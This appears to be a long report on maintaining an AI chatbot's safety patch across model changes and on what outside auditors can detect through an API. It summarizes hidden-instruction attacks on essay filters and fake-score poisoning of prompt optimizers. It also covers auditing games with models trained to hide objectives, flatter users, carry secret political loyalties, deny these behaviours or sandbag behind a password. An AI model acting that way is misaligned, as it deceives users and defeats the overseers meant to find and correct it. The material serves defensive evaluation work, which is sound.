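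Pinning a version helps, but the service around it can still change. Three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, it fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images, and advised affected customers to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default snapshot of the company's most capable September model as "gpt-6-astra", with no date, so the name wouldn't reveal an update.

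The API can also change how it delivers a prompt. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed how its Responses API handles the top-level "instructions" field, where a deployer can put its system prompt. A deployer who changes only the model name should check that the instructions still work on the first turn and on later ones. Adding a harmless, easily verified rule, such as ending every answer with a certain word, is enough to test this.

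A provider can also shut down the feature a deployer uses to store its patch. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 30 November 2026 for its reusable prompt objects and for its Evals dashboard and API. A deployer that used them to store its prompt and tests had to move both.

Snapshots don't last long either. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 nano 12 to 21 months after the dates in their snapshot names. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, and three months for specialized variants. It can retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

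These retirements affect much of the published evidence. Jawad and Brunel tested their protective shields on GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. GPT-5 mini shuts down on 11 December 2026 and the other two on 14 January 2027. Jawad and colleagues also certified prompts for two filter models, one of which was GPT-4o mini, and the certificates for that model don't carry over to its replacement.

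After a model change, the deployer has to retest the prompt, the filters and any judge that runs on the retired model. It should also look for instructions that corrected a habit of the old model. GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default, so OpenAI advises customers to revisit instructions like "be concise". If the pharmacy keeps that instruction from a wordier model, the new model might leave out the maximum daily dose.

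### Moving a prompt to another model

The largest measured loss comes from a filter. *AEGIS* (2025) used a search on GPT-4.1 mini to write a prompt that detects hidden instructions in student essays, such as an order to give full marks. The test set had 143 essays with real attacks from a university course and 100 without attacks. The table shows the missed-attack rate when other models used the same prompt, and when the search was run on those models instead.

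| Model running the filter | Starting prompt from GPT-4.1 mini | After 4 rounds on GPT-4.1 mini | After 8 rounds on GPT-4.1 mini | After 4 rounds on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 22% | 16% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99% | 93% | 85% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 79% | 61% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 9% | 2% | – |

Moving this filter from GPT-4.1 mini to the cheaper nano would raise the share of missed attacks from 16% to 85%. Nano still missed two thirds of the attacks after its own search, so it may be too weak for the task. Flash-Lite is capable enough, but the transferred prompt didn't suit it. A new search brought its missed-attack rate down to 11%.

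The effects are smaller on ordinary accuracy tasks. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimized a system prompt for each of several models and tried it on the others. The task was to decide whether one text follows from another, with 400 test cases. Transferred prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. They also changed about one answer in ten compared with the receiving model's usual prompt. Nearly stable accuracy can therefore hide many changed answers, and for the pharmacy some of those could contain doses.

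*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that prompts optimized on DeepSeek V3 usually also helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, but by less than they helped DeepSeek V3. In a few cases, GPT-4.1 did worse than with the original prompt. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) comes closest to testing a version update. Its prompts, optimized on GPT-3.5 Turbo, still beat the default prompts by 1.3% to 3.3% on GPT-4o.

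Other transfers work well. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two other models solved significantly more chess puzzles with prompts optimized for different models. It also cites earlier evidence that prompts transfer better from small models to large ones than from large to small. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), ten prompts found on a model with 1.7 billion weights led two models with about 30 billion weights to give more varied and novel creative answers. On one of the larger models, these prompts scored higher for quality and novelty than prompts found on that model, though the experiment covered one dataset and one search.

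Upgrading therefore seems less risky than switching to a cheaper model. But most of these tests measured accuracy or creativity, and a safety rule could behave differently. The old prompt is a sensible starting candidate for a new search, but the deployer shouldn't assume it still works.

### Checking which model is answering

Some deployers buy access through a relay, a reseller that forwards requests to the provider. A dishonest relay can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. A patch tested on Claude Opus might then run on a much weaker model without the deployer's knowledge.

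Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, test for this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones keep changing. In between are questions to which one model gives the same answer every time, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often answer differently. These stable answers serve as a fingerprint:

1. The auditor asks the official model to propose facts with numerical answers, questions it again under different settings and keeps the questions with consistent answers.
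2. The auditor asks the remaining questions once more. The number of changed answers gives a 99% Clopper–Pearson upper bound, $p_0$, on how often the official model disagrees with itself.
3. The auditor sends the $n$ questions to the relay and counts the disagreements, $k$. The test reports a mismatch if $\Pr(X\ge k)<0.05$, where $X$ follows a binomial distribution with $n$ trials and probability $p_0$.

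For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 3 of 224 answers changed in the second step, which gives a $p_0$ of about 4.4%. A relay triggers an alarm if it disagrees on at least 16 of the 224 answers. One real relay disagreed on about 30 (13.4%).

In tests on 16 models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms when each model was compared with itself, or in 28 later self-comparisons. With no false alarms in 44 comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 90% confidence.

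KBF's main advantage over older methods is its low false-alarm rate, which matters because an honest relay's customers use many different prompts and settings. Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt, temperature and added documents while keeping the model the same. MET, which compares the distributions of two services' answers, wrongly reported a substitution in 29 of 30 tests, ZeroPrint in 23, LLMmap in 19 and IRIS in 6. KBF raised no false alarms and caught all 60 real substitutions.

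A relay can also send only some requests to a substitute model. In simulations with stored answers, two rounds of questions had a 95% chance of detecting this once a budget model handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. A substitute in a similar class to the original model had to handle 22% to 55% of requests for the same chance of detection.

The test flagged seven of 28 model services on six real relay platforms. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models, and two of the seven were close to the threshold. A flag shows that a service's answers differ from the official model's, but the cause could be something other than a cheaper model.

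The test is cheap enough to repeat often. One audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, and preparing questions for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total. But a fingerprint designed to ignore system prompts will probably miss an extra instruction that a relay adds to the pharmacy's prompt. A model's safety behavior can also change while its factual knowledge stays the same, so the pharmacy still needs to test the patch directly.

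### Corrupted feedback

If a deployer keeps improving its prompt using feedback, anyone who can influence the feedback can influence the prompt. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* measured this with GPT-4.1, which both answered requests and rewrote its own system prompt over 50 steps, using the optimizer TextGrad. In most runs, all the training requests were harmful ones from the benchmark HarmBench. The table shows the attack success rate on 300 other HarmBench requests, before the search and at its worst step. (The changes are in percentage points, and rounding explains the small mismatches.)

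| What the optimizer received | Before | Worst step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine helpfulness scores | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Genuine correctness scores | 8% | 27% | +18 |
| Harmfulness scores presented as helpfulness | 7% | 54% | +48 |
| Helpfulness scores, plus fake scores written into the requests | 7% | 30% | +23 |
| The same, with 10% HarmBench requests and the rest mostly harmless | 8% | 18% | +10 |
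| Fake scores in all requests, with the defense | 7% | 15% | +7 |

An attacker would have to compromise the judge or the service that hosts it to alter the real scores, but the fake-score attack requires only the ability to send requests. The attacker adds a score of 10 to requests that are likely to get a harmful answer and 0 to the others, and the optimizer uses these numbers as if they were real feedback.

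The defense marks the beginning and end of every user request so that the optimizer can identify a fake score as part of the request. This removes most of the fake scores' effect, but attack success still rose by 7 points with them, compared with a 2-point fall without them.

Reporting the worst of 50 steps exaggerates the danger for someone who would have stopped at another step. But this choice of measure can't explain the large increases, because the run with genuine helpfulness scores used the same measure and never rose above its starting rate.

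The second row may be the most relevant for an honest deployer. The training requests in that run were harmful, but nobody had tampered with the scores, and optimizing for correctness still made the model less safe. The pharmacy could have the same problem if its customers rate quick answers higher, since the optimizer might then drop the question about a child's weight. A safety test kept out of the optimization would catch this, whether or not anyone meant to cause it.

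### Long conversations, tools and conflicting instructions

A system prompt has to work on every turn of a conversation. Even if the chatbot follows a rule on 99% of turns and never gets worse, it has a 26% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 30 independent turns. At 97%, the chance is 60%.

Users may also push back against the rules. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents still followed their instructions after such pressure 97.1% of the time with a Gemma model, 94.5% with DeepSeek and 93.8% with GLM. Replacing Gemma with GLM would raise the violation rate from 2.9% to 6.2%. The 95% confidence interval for this 3.3-point increase is 0.7 to 6.2 points, so its true size is quite uncertain.

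An update can also arrive in the middle of a conversation, and the new model has to continue from the old one's answers. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) had one model write the earlier turns and another answer the last question about a text. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.793 (out of 1) after turns by GPT-5 mini and 0.758 after turns by GPT-5 nano, although the confidence intervals overlap. Across the tested pairs, a formula with one number for the earlier model and one for the model that took over explained 83% of the variation in how much a switch changed scores on this test, and 85% on a test of following instructions over several turns. A deployer could use such a formula to choose which switches to test by replaying saved conversations on the new model.

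Tools and files add text that may contradict the system prompt. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models but can be more sensitive to instructions in files it reads. Unclear or conflicting instructions can make it stop early, so OpenAI recommends checking these files and stating which instructions take priority.

The guide's sample prompts could cause this kind of conflict. One of them, meant to make the model work more independently, includes an instruction not to add "unsolicited warnings, disclaimers, approval flows" because of hypothetical risks. If the pharmacy copied this text during a migration, the chatbot might stop giving warnings that the original patch had added.

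The pharmacy can measure the effect by asking the same test questions on turns 1, 10 and 30, with and without tool results. A filter that checks each answer separately provides some protection because its input doesn't include the earlier conversation.

### Whom the patch protects

Even a well-maintained patch protects only the pharmacy's own customers, not a parent who asks ChatGPT the same question.

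EU law distinguishes between changing a model and building a product around it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties such as documenting it. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. The indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

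If the company can't find that figure, it can use a third of the Act's threshold instead. For models presumed to pose systemic risk, the threshold is $10^{25}$ operations, and a third of it is about $3.3\times10^{24}$. A prompt or an external filter doesn't train the model, so it doesn't count under this criterion.

Ordinary fine-tuning also stays far below the limit. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes roughly $6\times10^{20}$ operations, less than a five-thousandth of the limit.

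The pharmacy can still have duties for its chatbot. The Act treats the finished product as an AI *system*, and a company that develops one and puts it into service under its own name is normally its provider. A prompt that gives a general-purpose system a purpose the Act classifies as high-risk can make the company responsible as the provider of a high-risk system.

### A maintenance plan and its cost

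To keep its patch working, the pharmacy needs a frozen test set, which it uses to check new versions and never to write or choose prompts. The set could contain:

- 2,300 ordinary questions about medicines
- 200 past failures, each sent five times
- 450 harmless questions that resemble the failures
- 250 saved conversations with about 10,000 tokens of history, of which the chatbot answers the last message

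A full run takes 4,000 queries. The pharmacy should set the passing score in advance. For example, with 36 or fewer failures on the 2,300 ordinary questions, the pharmacy can be 90% confident that the true failure rate is below 2%, provided the questions are representative.

The judge needs to stay fixed too, since a new judge can change the scores even when the chatbot hasn't changed. The pharmacy should keep a few hundred answers that a pharmacist has labeled and use them to check any replacement judge.

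Each week, the pharmacy can also send 200 difficult questions on which the patched chatbot fails about 10% of the time. This is enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 52 weekly checks will produce two or three false alarms a year, so the pharmacy should repeat the check before acting on an alarm.

The pharmacy should run the full test after every relevant fix by the provider and every edit to the prompt, filters or tools. The plan below assumes one such run a month. It also assumes that the pharmacy moves to a new model twice a year. Each time, it runs the full test on both the old and new models, and does a new prompt search (12,900 queries) and a new red-teaming search (20,000 queries). The costs assume that GPT-6.1 Sol is both chatbot and judge, at the earlier rates of 0.7 cents per query and 0.3 cents per judgment. Each long conversation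 costs 2.5 cents instead of 0.7.

| Activity | Times a year | Queries each time | Queries a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly check | 52 | 200 | 10,400 | $104 |
| Full test after a fix or edit | 12 | 4,000 | 48,000 | $534 |
| Move to a new model | 2 | 40,900 | 81,800 | $836 |
| Total | | | 140,200 | $1,474 |

If the model spends 2,000 tokens on reasoning before each answer, the total rises to about $4,300. A relay customer should add a fingerprint test, which costs less than a dollar each time.

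When a new snapshot fails, the pharmacy can stay on the old one until its shutdown date and use the time to search for a better prompt. If the pharmacy can't postpone the update, it can send all questions about children's doses to a pharmacist until the chatbot passes again.

Checking the results may well cost more than the queries. If the judge flags 3% of the 140,200 answers and a pharmacist spends a minute on each flagged answer, reviewing them takes about 70 hours a year.

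## What auditors can learn and change through an API

The pharmacy can measure and patch its own chatbot, but people who use the same model elsewhere depend on the provider. An outside auditor who wants to protect them must find failures, estimate how often they happen, and get the provider to fix them.

Optimization helps most with finding failures. Estimating how often they happen requires a random sample of realistic inputs. Auditors rarely have one because only the provider and its deployers see the real traffic. An auditor can measure the failure rate on questions they wrote, but the rate for actual users may be quite different.

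To get a failure fixed, the auditor can send the provider the inputs that cause it and then test the next version. The auditor can strengthen the report by using a prompt search to find an instruction that prevents the failure, which shows that the model can do better. But the provider decides whether to retrain the model, add a filter or do nothing. It may also fix only the reported wordings, so the auditor should leave some failing inputs out of the report and use them to test the next version.

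### The debate over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need much more than an API. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box* access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune. The paper also calls for *outside-the-box* access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

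Their main objection to black-box audits is that a model has too many possible inputs to test, so the results depend on auditors' guesses about which ones matter. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. An auditor who can only query the model can only collect examples in which it does or doesn't. Access to the activations would also let them check whether a classifier can tell from those activations if a user is conservative or liberal. If it can't, that is stronger evidence than the examples that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

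Casper and colleagues also point out that an API keeps auditors from testing the parts of a system separately. Suppose one model writes harmful answers 5% of the time and a filter catches 98% of them, while another model has no filter and writes harmful answers 0.1% of the time. Users of both systems see a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, but someone who learns to evade the first system's filter will get one 5% of the time. Finally, queries reveal little about why a failure happens. The developer can train on the failing examples, but this may not fix the underlying problem.

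They concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, partly because text doesn't allow small continuous changes. But they say no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The guarantees of the certified filters described earlier, for example, assume that future inputs resemble the test cases.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access. The same training data or procedure can produce models that behave very differently, so an auditor can't learn from documents alone how the released model behaves. Queries test the released model itself, much as a crash test does for a car. The same test also works on different models and doesn't need rewriting when a developer changes the architecture.

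Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and that auditors sometimes need log probabilities or other information. They would treat the audit as a hypothesis test and base the amount of extra access on the evidence the test requires. Casper and colleagues would give auditors deeper access whenever the stakes warrant more scrutiny.

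The verdict from a hypothesis test also depends on who has the burden of proof, which is a legal choice. Suppose a provider says that its model gives a wrong dose at most 1% of the time, and an auditor finds 8 wrong doses in 500 answers. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a result at least this bad would occur about 13% of the time, so the auditor hasn't disproved the claim, but the provider can't use the result to prove it either.

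The results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice only if the system treats the auditor like any other user. Cen and Alur go too far when they say the match is guaranteed, because a model may detect a test, and a developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing anything else.

### What auditing games have found

Researchers can test both positions with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known game in 2025 with a model trained with the hidden objective of exploiting the systems that score its answers. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only API access. This fits Casper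 and colleagues' argument, but a single team's failure could be bad luck. The game also can't show whether the weights or the training data explain the other teams' success.

In a much larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained them not to admit to these behaviors. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

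| What the agent could use | Successful runs | Possible on the newest closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including system prompts | 35.5% | Yes |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% | Yes |
| Chat, plus many answers with a prefilled beginning | 51.6% | Mostly not |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the target model | 53.2% | No |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text | 58.0% | No |

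In the last three rows, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. Without this help, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat.

The white-box tools, which read or changed the model's activations, did worse than the best black-box tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. One reason is that the agent often misread the tools' output or followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such tools better, so access to the weights may still be useful.

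It also doesn't show that a public API is enough. The three best tools count as black-box because they don't need the model's activations, but they do need control over how the conversation is formatted, which today's chat APIs mostly don't allow. An outsider's result would be closer to the 35.5% for ordinary chat, and even that is an overestimate because an auditor would have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

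One hidden behavior shows how much formatting can matter. A model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, but when the tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

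The most difficult group of models had learned their behavior from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can tell when a model deliberately underperforms. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They correctly identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

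The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Flagging every model would have given the same score. But training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in both underperforming models. Training didn't reliably identify those models because it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too.

In all of these games, researchers planted the flaws on purpose. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether those results carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that naturally occurring problems may be harder to find, because they could involve more of the model than narrow fine-tuning does.

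### Why a search can miss a secret trigger

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studied models that secretly favor a particular politician in certain conversations and otherwise behave normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions for triggering it. The paper audited the models with five black-box techniques that used fixed prompts, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the beginning of its answer.

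None of the techniques detected anything until the auditors knew which politician the model favored. Knowing that the model might have a secret loyalty didn't help, and neither did knowing the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, each technique succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts on the main models. The exact rates are uncertain because each technique had only 30 attempts per model.

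Petri, which adapts its questions during a conversation, also couldn't reliably distinguish these models from ordinary ones when it wasn't given the name. Even when Lamerton and Roger gave it both the name and the circumstances, the comparison was difficult because some ordinary models also produced answers that looked loyal.

An auditor could try every plausible politician in every plausible situation, but this would be expensive. With 1,000 politicians, 100 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, the audit would take 2 million conversations. At ten turns each and the earlier rate of 0.7 cents per query, they would cost $140,000, not counting judge calls. An automated check of the training data did find suspicious examples, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors access to more than the model itself.

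An exact trigger is even harder to find. Suppose the pharmacy's model gives a wrong dose only if a message begins with a certain string of eight lowercase letters and digits. There are $36^8$ such strings, or about 2.8 trillion. The chance of finding the right one with $n$ different guesses is

$$P=\frac{n}{36^8}$$

An auditor who spent $7,000 on a million queries would have a 1 in 2.8 million chance of success. A 50% chance would take 1.4 trillion queries and cost nearly $10 billion.

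If the score rose a little with every correct character, the auditor could find the characters one by one. This would take at most $8\times36=288$ queries and cost about $2. With an exact trigger, a guess with seven correct characters gets the same score as one with none, so the auditor can't search this way.

A better optimizer can't solve this problem. When nearby scores are all the same, a zeroth-order method estimates a gradient of zero, CMA-ES ranks all its candidates equally, and the scores give Bayesian optimization no basis for choosing one input over another. A language model that proposes new prompts has no failures to learn from. It may guess a natural trigger, such as a company's name, but not a random string.

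Auditors can find short, natural triggers by testing every candidate. If the trigger is a pair of adjacent words from a list of 10,000, there are 100 million possible pairs. A 200-word message contains 199 pairs, so about 500,000 carefully arranged messages can cover them all for $3,500. This assumes that the trigger works anywhere in a message and that the failure shows up immediately.

Auditors who have a model's weights can look for signals that its outputs don't provide. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple classifiers used activations to recognize models with hidden triggers, though nobody knows whether this would work on models trained to avoid detection.

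Most ordinary failures are easier to find because they affect many similar inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in small models that predict stroke outcomes. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits through queries alone. But these models took only 25 input variables and returned exact numbers. The flaws were also broad, and one kind made the model underestimate the risk for 6% to 13% of patients.

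Even there, 60% of GPT-6 Astra's reports that the researchers could check failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. A program written specifically for the three kinds of flaw found all of them.

### Account rules and rate limits

An auditor can also lose access to the model, because a search for harmful answers looks much like an attack and the provider's automated monitoring may not distinguish the two. Providers can suspend accounts, and their classifiers can cut off a conversation, as with Claude Fable 5. If the most harmful conversations are cut off more often, the auditor loses the most important data. A search that counts every blocked answer as a refusal by the model will also make the model look safer than it is.

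*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research on most sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Others delayed publication, shared results only with close contacts or chose less sensitive topics. Companies ran access programs for researchers but decided whom to admit.

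Longpre and colleagues proposed that researchers who act in good faith and follow a company's disclosure rules get a legal safe harbor, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbor, which would protect their accounts. For the technical safe harbor, a company could, for example, let universities or nonprofits approve researchers, or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Neither safe harbor would require the company to reveal anything about the model's internals.

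Rate limits can also make an audit inconclusive, especially for agents that take hours per task. Suppose an evaluator can run 20 four-hour tasks at once. One week allows 840 tasks, but distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 tasks per version. Four weeks would allow 3,360, enough to test one version but not to compare two.

### What evaluators get beyond the public API

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives some evaluators more access than ordinary customers have. Companies don't have to follow the code, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The Commission has been able to demand access to models since August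 2026.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign it to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to released models. The rules for testing before release, summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), give examples of what adequate access can include.

| | Public API | EU code, after release | EU code, before release |
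|---|---|---|---|
| Version with the fewest safety measures | No | Yes | Among the examples |
| The model's reasoning (chain of thought) | Only a summary on Claude Fable 5 | Yes, if available | Among the examples |
| Logits | Logprobs on some models | Not listed | Among the examples |
| Activations and gradients | No | Not listed | Among the examples |

The code also contains a limited safe harbor. A company may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

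These rules probably wouldn't help someone investigating the pharmacy's wrong doses, because the code is about systemic risks, meaning dangers on a very large scale. Companies also publish their own criteria for choosing evaluators, and they can skip outside testing for models that are similarly safe to ones already assessed. It isn't clear that the safe harbor protects a researcher who simply opens an account.

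For serious risks, however, the code gives outside findings more influence over the provider. If a finding materially undermines the provider's argument that its model is acceptably safe, the provider has to update its safety report. If the provider concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, it has to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, though the auditor can't choose which.

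In practice, evaluators have often had less access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveys practice up to January 2026 and reports that most evaluators could only query the model, although some could also see its reasoning. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

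### Which extra access would help most

Providers should probably offer fixed snapshots first. Without the old version of a model, an auditor can't check whether a fix worked, and other researchers can't repeat the audit. Keeping an old snapshot available to a few evaluators takes some of the provider's computing capacity but reveals nothing new about the model. Fixed snapshots would also help before release. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change so much during a long evaluation that the results no longer apply to the released version.

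A version without filters would let auditors measure the model and its filters separately. They could then see that the system in the earlier example depends on its filter to hide a 5% failure rate. They should also test the complete product, because that is what people use.

Fine-tuning would help auditors most when they suspect that a model is hiding a capability. Taylor and colleagues' models regained their full performance after training on one correct example, while changing the prompt was unreliable. Their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides its abilities to serve its own goals. Auditors don't need the weights, because the provider can run the training on its own servers. OpenAI has withdrawn public fine-tuning, which makes a separate arrangement for evaluators more important.

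With log probabilities, an auditor could measure a rare failure with one query instead of thousands of sampled answers, but only if the failure depends on a single token at a known position. If the model reasons before it answers, each result applies to only one line of reasoning, so the auditor would have to average over many.

Charnock and colleagues warn that log probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that a leak of successful fine-tuning methods or filter weaknesses could help attackers. They think providers can usually manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting evaluators' accounts and logging their activity.
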